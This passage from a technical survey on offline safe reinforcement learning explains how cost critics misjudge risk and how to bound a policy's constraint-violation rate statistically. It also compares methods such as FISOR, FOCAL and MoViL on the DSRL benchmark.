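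Overestimates of cost can also cause violations if they make nearly every state appear infeasible. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of FISOR that identifies the feasible region with a cumulative-cost critic. The critic's errors around zero made the estimated infeasible region far too large. Reward fell on all eight tasks, and normalized cost rose from 0.55 to 5.12 on DroneRun and from 0.11 to 2.16 on CarCircle. This is probably because the policy was trained to minimize estimated cost in nearly every state, and the estimates were too inaccurate to guide it to safety.

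### Actions that the log does not contain

Training a critic for the safest possible behaviour requires the lowest future cost available from the next state s′, estimated as the minimum of Q̂(s′, a′) over actions a′. The log contains one action at s′ and perhaps a few more at similar states. The network still produces an estimate for every action, but no data keep the estimates accurate for actions unlike any in the log. Taking the minimum selects the lowest estimate, however unreliable it is, and Zheng and colleagues warn that this can cause severe underestimation of future cost.

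Suppose a log shows cars approaching an obstacle with steering angles between 0 and 10 degrees, and the estimated future cost falls from 4 to 2 over that range. A critic network that continues the trend predicts −2 at 30 degrees, where a real car might roll over. An engineer could raise the estimate to 0, since future cost can't be negative, but 0 is still the lowest possible cost. The critic then uses this estimate to learn the future cost of earlier states, so a whole stretch of road leading up to the obstacle may appear free of risk.

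This is extrapolation error, and it affects states as well as actions. Balim and colleagues describe how a policy that departs from the behaviour policies reaches states that the log represents poorly. The estimates are worse there, so the policy makes more mistakes and may drift further from the data. Sikchi and colleagues make a similar point about online learning, where estimates can be arbitrarily bad outside the states that the current policy visits. They limit how far each update can move the policy and then collect new data with it. Offline methods can impose a similar limit but can't collect new data.

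### The lowest of many noisy estimates

Taking a minimum causes underestimation even when the log covers every action well. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 5, and the critic estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten averages 3.46, because the expected minimum of ten such errors is −1.54. The expected minimum is −0.56 with two actions and −2.51 with 100.

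In general,

E[ min over a of Q̂(s, a) ] ≤ min over a of E[ Q̂(s, a) ],

because the minimum favours actions whose errors happen to be negative. Ten equally good actions are an unfavourable case. If one action is much cheaper than the rest, the minimum nearly always selects it and the bias almost disappears. Errors that all actions share cause no selection bias either, since they don't affect which estimate is lowest.

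Both Gao and colleagues and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) use this argument to explain underestimated costs. The latter adds that the bias can accumulate, because the critic learns from its own estimates of the next state. To see how much, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1 and every state has ten equally good actions. Each minimum is too low by 0.154 on average, and the target also inherits the bias already present at the next state. The bias settles where it reproduces itself, at

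γ × 0.154 / (1 − γ) ≈ 15

for γ = 0.99, if nothing prevents the estimates from going below 0. That is enough to hide a true cost of 15.

Training a policy to lower its estimated cost steers it towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even if the method doesn't take an explicit minimum. The same happens when the policy acts. When FISOR picks the lowest-scoring of its 16 candidates, that score is too low on average, even if the critic has no bias for any single candidate. If all 16 are equally safe and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the score is expected to be too low by 1.77 standard deviations of the error.

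To avoid overestimating reward, many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower estimate, but doing the same for cost can lead to underestimating it. Hu and colleagues use the lower of two cost estimates. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this lowers the estimate by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Both Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues instead use the higher of their two safety estimates. The method of Hu and colleagues still keeps the average cost within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, so the bias isn't necessarily large enough to violate an average constraint. The margin is small on some tasks, such as CarButton2, where the normalized cost is 0.99.

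### Few recorded violations

A log from a careful controller contains few violations, so a critic trained on it can learn little about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose a log has 100,000 steps and 10 of them are unsafe. FISOR trains its value networks on batches of 256 steps, so only about 2.5 percent of batches would contain a violation. Over a million updates, each violation would still appear about 2,560 times, and the network may memorize these 10 cases without learning what makes similar situations dangerous.

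Experiments with smaller logs have given mixed results. When Zheng and colleagues cut the training data to a tenth, all the competing methods they tested failed. Wang and Zhang trained their safety classifiers on 25 to 100 percent of the data and found little change in reward or cost on three tasks. However, they kept the behaviour policy and the separate cost critic fixed, so only part of the system had less data. A quarter of a large log may also cover much the same situations as the whole, and the variety of dangerous situations in a log matters more than its number of steps.

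### Luck mistaken for control

Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. avoid unseen actions by estimating the lowest value among logged actions only, using an expectile, which is an average that weights values above and below it differently. FISOR weights logged values below its estimate Vₕ(s) nine times as heavily as those above it, which pulls the estimate towards the low end.

Suppose a share q of the logged values at a state are −1, meaning safe, and the rest are 25. The estimate V then satisfies

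0.9 × q × (V + 1) = 0.1 × (1 − q) × (25 − V).

Setting V = 0 gives q = 2.5/3.4, or about 73.5 percent. The critic classifies the state as feasible if at least this share of the logged values are safe.

In a deterministic environment, q is the share of logged actions that are safe. If only half are safe, V is 1.6 and the critic errs on the side of caution by classifying the state as infeasible, even though a policy could take a safe action every time.

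In a random environment, the difference between −1 and 25 may be due to luck alone. Suppose the only available action ends in disaster 25 percent of the time. Its average value is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 25 = 5.5, so a critic that averages over the possible outcomes correctly rejects it. In a continuous environment, though, the same state and action rarely occur twice in a log. A network flexible enough to fit each outcome separately does not average them, and the expectile, which is meant to approximate the minimum over actions, then favours lucky outcomes instead. With q = 0.75, V falls slightly below 0 and the state counts as feasible. Real networks average to some extent, so their error should usually be smaller than this.

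Wang and Zhang's method has a related weakness. It trains a network on whether each logged step was safe and led to a state the method still classes as viable, meaning safe behaviour remains possible from there. They show that with an extreme expectile, any state with a success probability above 0 receives the top score. In practice, they correct the scores and keep states with an estimated success probability of at least 10 percent. In a deterministic environment, a 10 percent success rate means some logged actions work, and the policy can choose one of them every time.

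If every driver brakes on an icy bend and only 20 percent of cars get through, no choice of action can raise that success rate, but the method would still class the bend as viable. Its second test, for individual actions, requires an estimated success probability of at least 99 percent and should reject braking on the bend. But the test can accept an earlier action that always leads to the bend, because the bend is classed as viable. Wang and Zhang's theorem on recovering the viable states does not cover this case because it assumes deterministic transitions.

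### Limited networks and training

FISOR's value networks have two hidden layers of 256 units each. If the true value jumps from −1 to 25 between two nearly identical steering angles, such a network usually learns a gradual slope, which can cross 0 on the wrong side of the jump. Results also vary between training runs because the initial weights and data order are random, and because the critic's targets change as the critic changes.

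These errors also affect how the policy learns. FISOR uses advantage-weighted regression, which imitates logged actions but gives more weight to those with a better estimated value. The weight is exp(A/β), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the state's value and the constant β sets how strongly A affects the weight. Keswani and colleagues calculate that if A has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average weight is too large by a factor of exp(σ²/2β²). This factor is 1.6 when σ = β and 7.4 when σ = 2β. The variance of the weights grows even faster, so a few actions with overestimated advantages can dominate training.

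Zheng and colleagues cap the weights at 100 or 150. Keswani and colleagues replace them with an update whose variance grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error. They compared the two approaches on two tasks, using the same safety critics and the same rule for choosing actions. The version with capped weights exceeded the cost limit at several points during training, while the replacement stayed below it. This result matches the theory's prediction, though it comes from only two tasks.

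### What discounting does without any learning error

Even a perfectly trained critic can class a doomed state as safe. In FISOR's discounted equation, each value is an average of h(s), with weight 1 − γ, and the larger of h(s) and the next state's value, with weight γ. Let h be −1 in safe states and M in unsafe ones, and suppose that a violation k steps ahead is unavoidable. The unsafe state itself has a value of M. One step earlier the value is −(1 − γ) + γM, and each further step back applies the same rule:

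Vₖ = −(1 − γ) + γ Vₖ₋₁,  V₀ = M.

The solution is

Vₖ = −1 + (M + 1) γᵏ.

For M = 1, the value is −1 + 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is about +0.01 at k = 68 and −0.0003 at k = 69. If an unavoidable violation is 69 or more steps away, the critic therefore classifies the state as safe, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

The discounted value is never higher than the true worst violation, because averaging h(s) with a number that is at least as large can't give a result above that number. Discounting can therefore make an infeasible state appear feasible, but not the reverse.

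A larger M moves the point at which the sign changes, which is the first whole number k with k ≥ ln(M + 1) / ln(1/γ):

| Discount factor | M = 1 | M = 25 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 64 steps | 135 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 325 steps | 688 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 3,257 steps | 6,906 steps |

The horizon grows with the logarithm of M + 1, so doubling M + 1 at γ = 0.99 adds only about 69 steps. Classifying violations correctly up to 1,000 steps ahead would require M above 23,000. Zheng and colleagues use M = 25 in their main experiments and M = 1 in imitation-learning experiments on simulated driving, with γ = 0.99 in both. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average predicted value was close to 0, a criterion that doesn't account for the length of the horizon.

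Raising M can make the critic's errors larger, because the network has to fit values as large as M, while the value of a safe state stays at −1. Suppose the error grows in proportion to M, from 0.1 at M = 1 to 2.5 at M = 25. Underestimates of this size move the sign change from 69 to 60 steps before a violation for M = 1, and from 325 to 200 steps for M = 25. The critic still detects violations further ahead with the larger M, but an overestimate of 2.5 would give a perfectly safe state a value of +1.5, and the critic would classify it as infeasible.

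Wang and Zhang also stress that this thinner margin lets small fitting errors reverse the classification of distant dangers. In their own experiment, they simulated a car steering around a round obstacle at constant speed and compared each method's classification of states with an accurate numerical solution. FISOR erred toward caution, however, classing 5.52 percent of the safe states as unsafe and 0.00 percent of the unsafe states as safe. Wang and Zhang's method agreed better with the numerical solution overall but classed 0.42 percent of the unsafe states as safe.

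The geometry of the task explains why no discounting error appeared. The obstacle has a radius of 0.8, and the car moves 0.1 per step with a minimum turning radius of 1. A car heading straight for the obstacle can still turn away until it is about 0.7 from the edge, so a collision becomes unavoidable only about ten steps before it happens. At that distance the discounted value is still clearly positive, even with M = 1. FISOR's caution probably comes from the expectile, because the log contains many random steering actions and too few of them are safe near the obstacle. The discounting error matters for systems where a violation becomes unavoidable long before it happens, such as a heavy ship that needs many control steps to stop.

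## Measure the feasibility rate

The bounds on critic error are too loose to predict how often a policy will break its constraint, so measuring the rate requires running the policy and counting how often it does. A small or badly chosen sample can make a policy look much safer than it is.

### Settle the test first

Evaluators should write down the constraint, the budget, the horizon and the starting states before running the first episode. The feasibility rate depends strongly on the budget, so the rate is not valid evidence if they choose the budget after seeing the episode costs. The horizon matters almost as much, because rare mistakes have more chances to occur in longer episodes.

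Starting states should come from the distribution that the policy will face in use. Some may lie outside the feasible region, where the theorem doesn't apply, so it helps to report a second rate for only the starting states that the theorem covers. The critic shouldn't be used to identify those states, because if it wrongly classed difficult ones as infeasible, the second rate would omit the policy's failures there.

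An episode passes if its total cost stays within the budget and fails otherwise. Storing the total cost, the starting state, the random seed and the step at which the budget ran out makes it easier to find the cause of a violation later.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a vendor delivers without giving access to their internals. An episode fails if it exceeds the budget or if the policy doesn't complete its task, because a policy could otherwise achieve zero violations by ending every episode immediately. For a feasibility rate, I would report these two outcomes separately, since a robot that stands still does satisfy the constraint. The rate can also mislead if the simulator ends the episode at the first collision. The crash then adds only 1 to the episode's cost, which is within a budget of 5, so the worst episodes pass.

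The test should also use the complete system, including any filter on actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that even a different control rate changes the system being evaluated.

The statistics below assume that episodes are independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state and draw new noise for each episode. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, 30 runs from the same starting state count as only one observation. Physical robots are harder to reset, and *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

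### From a count to a bound

Suppose k of n episodes break the constraint and the true violation rate is p. The chance of seeing k violations or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The exact 95 percent upper bound, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the p at which it has fallen to 5 percent. In software it takes one function call, for the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If one repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5 percent of the repetitions.

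With no violations, the sum has a single term and the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials, where doctors may see no side effects because there were few patients. Likewise, a policy may show no violations because it was tested on few episodes. If it has no violations in 20 episodes, the upper bound on its violation rate is 13.9 percent, and if it has none in 60, the bound is 4.9 percent. For larger n the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut that drug-safety specialists call the rule of three, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

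These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side, which raises the bound for 20 clean episodes from 13.9 to 16.8 percent, so it's worth checking which convention a paper uses.

If a policy breaks its constraint in 9 of 300 episodes, the observed violation rate is 3 percent and the exact upper bound is 5.2 percent, which supports a claimed feasibility rate of at least 94.8 percent. The two-sided interval for the feasibility rate runs from 94.4 to 98.6 percent. Many textbooks approximate the count with a normal distribution, which gives an upper bound of 3 + 1.645 × 0.98, or about 4.6 percent. If the project accepted a violation rate of at most 5 percent, the policy would pass under the approximation but fail under the exact bound.

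The approximation gets worse as violations become rarer. If there are none, it gives an interval of zero width, which would treat 20 episodes without a violation as proof of perfect safety. The Wilson interval, another common choice, avoids this problem, and *Physical AI* accepts either Wilson or Clopper-Pearson near 0 and 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) chooses Clopper-Pearson because Wilson intervals can miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows, especially near 0 and 1. Safety claims concern rates in those ranges, so I think the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is the better default, though it is somewhat cautious.

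### Choosing the number of episodes

GS and colleagues separate two numbers that people often confuse. The acceptable violation rate expresses how much risk the user will tolerate, and the confidence level expresses how sure the test should be that the policy meets it. "95 percent safe" could refer to either. Once both are fixed, the number of episodes follows. At 95 percent confidence:

| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes needed if none fails | Episodes needed if one fails | True rate that gives a 90% chance of no failure |
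|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 0.035% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 0.0035% |

Running only the minimum number of episodes is rarely a good plan, as the last column shows. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.05 percent, half the 0.1 percent target, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a violation. An engineer who expects an occasional violation should plan from the start to run more episodes and allow a few violations.

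Adding episodes after a failure makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the target is 5 percent and the true rate is exactly 5 percent. A single test of 59 episodes passes this policy 4.8 percent of the time. If the engineer extends the test to 93 episodes after one failure, and to 124 after two, the chance of passing at some point rises to 9.3 percent. The procedure as a whole is therefore invalid, even though each of the three bounds is valid alone. *Physical AI* makes the general point that bounds for a fixed sample don't allow optional stopping. Sequential tests do allow it, but their bounds are wider.

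The feasibility rate is often easier to bound than the average cost. If an episode can cost up to 1,000 and 60 test episodes all cost 0, the data are still compatible with a violation rate of 4.9 percent. If each violation cost the full 1,000, the average cost would be about 49. The 60 episodes therefore can't establish, without further assumptions, that the average cost is below 10.

A test of whether a change to the policy helped should run both versions from the same starting states with the same noise. Suppose the old policy fails 9 of 300 episodes and the new one fails 3, all of them among the original 9. The outcomes differ in six episodes, and the new policy succeeds in all six, which would happen by chance with probability 1/64, or 1.6 percent. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 9 in 300 with 3 in 300 would give a probability of about 7 percent. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for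 Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) also uses paired scenarios and applies Clopper-Pearson bounds to the two kinds of disagreement.

### Why one training run is not enough

All these bounds describe one trained policy, so they are appropriate if that policy will be deployed. A claim about a training method also requires testing policies from multiple runs, because two runs of the same method can produce policies with very different violation rates.

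In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) trained 20 policies for a simulated chemical reactor with identical settings and ran each for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. An episode failed if the reactor left its control invariant set, a set of states from which some control action can always keep the system inside the set. Every episode started inside this set and had no disturbances, so a better controller could have prevented each failure.

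The worst policy failed in 13.90 percent of its episodes and the best in 0.02 percent, or 2 out of 10,000. Someone who had trained only the best policy could have reported an upper bound of 0.06 percent on its failure rate. That bound would have been valid for the policy but very misleading about the method, whose average failure rate was 8.42 percent.

Pooling the episodes from all runs makes the confidence interval about 17 times too narrow. The 20 policies ran 200,000 episodes in total, and treating these as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 8.3 to 8.5 percent for the method's failure rate. But episodes from the same run share a policy, and the policies' failure rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard error of 4.5/√20, or 1.0 point, and an interval of about 6.3 to 10.5 percent.

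With m runs of n episodes each, the variance of the average rate is

σ²_run / m + σ²_episode / (mn),

where σ²_run measures the spread between policies and σ²_episode the randomness within each. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a three-level version of this formula. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. With the spread that Bo and colleagues found, 1,000 episodes divided among 3 runs would give a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. The same 1,000 divided among 20 runs would give about 1.3. Training is usually the expensive part, of course, so the second option may cost several times as much.

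Three runs can give a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate. Depending on which 3 of the 20 policies a researcher trained, the average failure rate would have been anywhere from 1.9 to 13.7 percent. The zero-failure formula can also be applied to the runs themselves, counting a run as good if its policy meets the target. If all three runs are good, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is still 63 percent. Some uncertainty remains even with 50 out of 50, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a two-sided interval of 92.9 to 100 percent for such a result.

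*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of the same algorithm with the same settings into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found that with ten runs of ten episodes each, adding episodes did little to reduce the variance.

It is less clear how many runs are enough. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten runs with 128 evaluation episodes. But a narrow interval can still be wrong. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking practice, repeated an entire evaluation 1,000 times and found that its bootstrap intervals became reliable only with more than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Few projects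 can do that many, so the practical minimum is to publish the violation count of every run so readers can see the spread.

The hierarchical bootstrap is a common way to combine both sources of variation. It resamples runs with replacement, then resamples episodes with replacement within each chosen run, recomputes the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses it with three runs and notes that the coverage is then only approximate. A worse flaw for safety work is that if no episode fails, every resample has a violation rate of 0, so the interval again has zero width.

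In offline learning, results also depend on which episodes the log happens to contain. Repeated training runs don't reveal this variation because they usually share the same log, so their spread reflects the initial network weights and the order of the data. Resampling whole episodes of the log before each run gives a rough idea of the variation, but it can't add dangerous situations that nobody recorded. The study by Bo and colleagues doesn't address this variation either, because its policies learned by trial and error in the simulator.

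When many policies are trained and the one with the best test result is chosen, that result also tends to understate the policy's true violation rate. If 20 policies all have a true violation rate of 8 percent and each runs 20 episodes, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one finishes without a violation. The chosen policy therefore needs a new test on episodes that were not used to choose it or to tune its safety margin.

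### What the standard benchmark measures

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL and its protocol. On each task, they test a method with three cost limits and three random seeds, running 20 evaluation episodes for each combination of limit and seed. They average the normalized cost over all limits, seeds and episodes to get one number per task. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the limits as 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the others.

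Averaging normalized costs over several limits can hide a failure even by the benchmark's own standard. Suppose a method has an average cost of 14 under a limit of 10, 18 under a limit of 20, and 20 under a limit of 40. The normalized costs are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.93, so the method counts as safe although its average cost exceeds the strictest limit by 40 percent. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) follows this protocol. It also charts the share of tasks that each method solves safely, but that share isn't a feasibility rate either.

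Keswani and colleagues use a stricter variant with a single limit per task, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, and three training runs of 20 episodes. They describe their results as "empirical safety under this protocol", which they distinguish from state-wise constraint satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues make a stronger claim, that FISOR is the only method that can guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks, but they support it with the same kind of average on the same benchmark.

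The average cost gives a lower bound on the feasibility rate. Every episode over the limit d contributes more than d to the total cost, so the share of such episodes is smaller than the average cost divided by d, which is the normalized cost. A normalized cost of 0.2 for a single limit therefore means that fewer than 20 percent of the test episodes exceeded it. With a normalized cost of 0.94, the share could be anywhere from zero to just under 94 percent.

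At the other extreme, Keswani and colleagues report a normalized cost of 0.00 on the running task HalfCheetahVel, where the limit is 10. Given rounding, the total cost over the 60 episodes was less than 0.005 × 10 × 60 = 3, so no episode exceeded the limit. This is the best possible result under the protocol, but the upper bound on the violation rate is still 4.9 percent, even ignoring differences between training runs.

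The protocol is reasonable for comparing many methods on 38 tasks without excessive computation, but it can't support a claim about rare violations. Reporting how many episodes in each run exceeded the limit would take no extra computation and would let readers calculate the bounds themselves.

### Violations too rare to meet by chance

Ruling out a violation rate of one in a million by ordinary testing takes about three million episodes without a violation. Faster simulators help, and Tomilin and colleagues report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. Testers can also make dangerous episodes more common in the test and then correct the estimated violation rate to account for the change.

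Importance sampling changes the probabilities of the random events. Imagine a drone that faces one gust per episode, with a strength x that follows a standard normal distribution, and that hits a wall when x exceeds 4. This happens in about 1 of 31,600 episodes. If the tester draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead, about half of the episodes end in a crash. Each crash then counts with the weight

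w(x) = (normal probability density of x) / (density used in the test) = exp(8 − 4x),

and the sum of these weights, divided by the number of episodes, estimates the true crash rate. In this example, 1,000 episodes give a standard error of about 7 percent of the answer. Ordinary testing would take about seven million episodes to do as well.

The method works this well because the tester knew where the danger was. Suppose the drone also crashes when x is below −4, in a gust from the other side. The true crash rate doubles, but the shifted distribution almost never produces such a gust. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a crash from that side would carry an enormous weight, but any real test will give half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error.

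Splitting concentrates the effort on episodes that are already going badly, without changing the probabilities. The tester defines a series of danger levels, such as distances to the nearest obstacle, and runs episodes until some of them reach the first level. The tester then restarts copies of the simulator from those states with new random noise, counts how often an episode goes on to the second level, and repeats this for each later level. If episodes reach each of four levels 10 percent of the time from the one before, and the fourth is a violation, the estimated violation rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 starts per level, the standard error is about 19 percent of the estimate in the ideal case. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 episodes for this precision.

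Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, with randomness after the restart so that the copies don't all repeat the same path. It also requires a measure of danger that rises before a violation. If a sensor fails suddenly while the robot is far from any obstacle, distance to obstacles doesn't reflect the danger, and splitting is no better than ordinary testing at finding the accident. The cost critic already scores every state, but in a false-safe error it gives a dangerous state a low score, so splitting based on those scores would concentrate the simulations elsewhere. When only a few episodes reach the first level, all later copies descend from them, and the estimate can be far off without showing much variation.

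Adversarial search uses an optimizer to look for starting states or disturbances that make the cost as high as possible. It is probably the fastest way to show that a policy is unsafe, but it doesn't measure the violation rate. The optimizer visits dangerous states far more often than the policy would in use, so 40 violations in 500 attempts don't imply a violation rate of 8 percent. If no attempt ends in a violation, the optimizer may have got stuck before finding one.

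A failure found by the search can still help estimate the violation rate. The tester first checks whether nearby starting states fail too, then measures how often ordinary episodes start in that region. If 0.2 percent of episodes start there, and 30 percent of those violate the constraint, the region adds 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, to the violation rate. Because other dangerous regions may exist, the sum over known regions is only a lower limit on the true rate.

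All three methods measure the rate in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance over a distribution of real environments and treats its limited set of real runs as the gold standard. A simulator that models tyre grip badly can produce a very precise but wrong estimate of how often skids occur.

### When nobody may run the policy

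When there is no simulator and a trial would be too dangerous, the only evidence is the log, which shows how often the behaviour policy broke the constraint but not how often the learned policy would break it.

Importance weighting corrects for the difference by giving more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If π is the new policy and π_β the behaviour policy, episode τ has the weight

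w(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / π_β(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_β(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of logged episodes with C(τ) > d, divided by the number of logged episodes. This estimate is unbiased if the action probabilities are correct and the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

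Importance weights become less reliable as episodes get longer, because each weight is a product of one ratio per step. Suppose there are two actions, the behaviour policy chooses each half the time, and the new policy differs only mildly, choosing them 60 and 40 percent of the time. The average squared ratio at each step is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04, so the average squared weight of an episode with T steps is 1.04ᵀ. Dividing the number of logged episodes by this figure gives a rough effective sample size. For a log of 10,000 episodes, it is about 198 at T = 100, about 4 at T = 200, and effectively zero at T = 1,000.

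Policies that always take the same action in a given state are even harder to evaluate from logged episodes. If the behaviour policy takes the new policy's action 90 percent of the time, a 100-step episode matches the new policy throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With continuous actions such as steering angles, no logged episode matches. A policy that picks the best of 16 candidates usually has no simple formula for π(a | s).

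Only a few episodes have a large weight, and usually none of them contains a violation, so the estimated violation rate comes out close to 0. Occasionally one does, and the estimate is far too high. These errors average out over many logs, but an engineer has only one log, and it will usually make the policy look safer than it is.

Some of the variance is avoidable. Costs are never negative, so once an episode exceeds its budget, it stays over. Later actions can't change that, so the episode's weight can leave them out. This helps with early violations but hardly at all with late ones. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes also keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but biases it in small samples.

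π_β is often unknown too, because the log mixes several controllers, so a model has to estimate it. If the model's estimate is off by 1 percent in the same direction at every step, the importance weight is off by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000.

The alternative is to train a critic on the violation event itself. Let F(s, b, a) be the probability that the policy exceeds its budget from here on, when b is the remaining budget and a is the next action. Then

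F(s, b, a) = 1 if c(s, a) > b, and otherwise F(s, b, a) = E[ F(s′, b − c(s, a), a′) ],

where a′ is the action that the new policy takes in the next state. F is 0 once the episode has ended, and if episodes have a fixed length, the number of remaining steps has to be part of the state. Averaging F over the starting states gives the violation rate. The training uses single steps of the log, so it can combine pieces of different episodes, and there is no long product of ratios.

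This check is circular because the new critic has to extrapolate from the same log as the cost critic that shaped the policy. The new critic's training target uses F at the action a′, which the new policy chooses and the log may not contain. If the cost critic underestimated the risk of an action that is not in the log, the new critic has no data to correct the mistake, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues consider accurately estimating a trained policy's safety the key challenge for offline methods based on Q-learning, and call for better techniques.

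One useful check is to train the event critic for the behaviour policy first and compare its prediction with the share of held-out logged episodes that exceeded the budget. If the critic predicts 2 percent but 6 percent of those episodes exceeded the budget, there is no reason to trust it on a new policy. A good match is less informative, because it tests the critic only on actions in the log.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches, using the critic for a first estimate and importance weights to correct its errors on logged steps. When the critic is accurate, the corrections are small and so is the variance. The weights can still become extremely large over hundreds of steps, and the estimator can't correct the critic's errors where the log has no data.

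## How close published methods come to 100 percent

Papers on offline methods mostly publish average costs, so readers can usually work out only a lower bound on the feasibility rate. Four methods with safety theorems have results on DSRL. FISOR (Zheng and colleagues), feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning (FOCAL; Keswani and colleagues), and monotone viability learning (MoViL; Wang and Zhang) aim for zero violations. BCRL (Brahmanage and Kumar) aims to keep the cost within a budget.

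The share of episodes over the limit is also lower than the normalized cost when both are averaged across many tasks and limits, as long as each episode's cost is divided by its own limit. FISOR's normalized cost averages about 0.24 over all its tasks, so at least 75 percent of its test episodes stayed within the limit, even allowing for rounding in the published figures.

| Method | Tasks | Cost limit | Test episodes per task | Average normalized cost: Safety-Gymnasium / Bullet / MetaDrive | Tasks with a score of 0.00 | Episodes within the limit |
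|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 | 10 for Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 60 | 0.35 / 0.10 / 0.25 | 7 | at least 75% |
| FOCAL | 26 | 10 for Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 60 | 0.39 / 0.17 / 0.70 | 10 | at least 56% |
| MoViL | 17 | 10 | 60 | not tested / 0.04 / 0.03 | 5 | at least 96% |
| BCRL | 38 | three limits per task | 180 | 0.57 / 0.67 / 0.81 | none of the 28 in the main table | at least 34% |

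Safety-Gymnasium has navigation and running tasks, Bullet-Safety-Gym has simpler robots that run or circle, and MetaDrive is a driving simulator. The percentages in the last column are minimums, not estimates. FOCAL's actual percentage could be close to 100 if most of its episodes had moderate costs below the limit. BCRL's minimum is low partly because the method may use its whole cost budget, so a score just under 1 can be what its users want.

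### Scores above zero

For the three methods designed for zero violations, any score above 0 means that the policy broke its constraint. FISOR scored above 0 on 19 of 26 tasks, FOCAL on 16 of 26 and MoViL on 12 of 17. Because scores are rounded, a policy with a score of 0.00 can still have one or two units of cost.

MoViL has the lowest average cost, about 0.35 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, those steps could all fall in a few episodes or be spread over more than a third of all episodes. MoViL's feasibility rate is therefore at least 96 percent with a budget of 10, but it could be as low as 60 percent with a budget of 0, the budget that matches its stated aim.

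Some of these violations may come from the data that MoViL imitates. Its basic policy is trained on logged episodes with a total cost of at most 10, using only the 20 percent of those with the highest return, so it can learn from episodes that contain violations. A safety filter then has to catch the unsafe actions. When Wang and Zhang removed the filter, the average cost on the eight Bullet tasks came close to the limit.

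The different cost limits make the scores hard to compare. On the Bullet tasks, FISOR's score of 0.10 with a limit of 5 is an average cost of 0.5 per episode, while MoViL's 0.04 with a limit of 10 is 0.4. FISOR's cost is therefore only slightly higher, although its score is more than twice as high. On MetaDrive, the difference in cost is large, at about 1.2 per episode for FISOR and 0.3 for MoViL.

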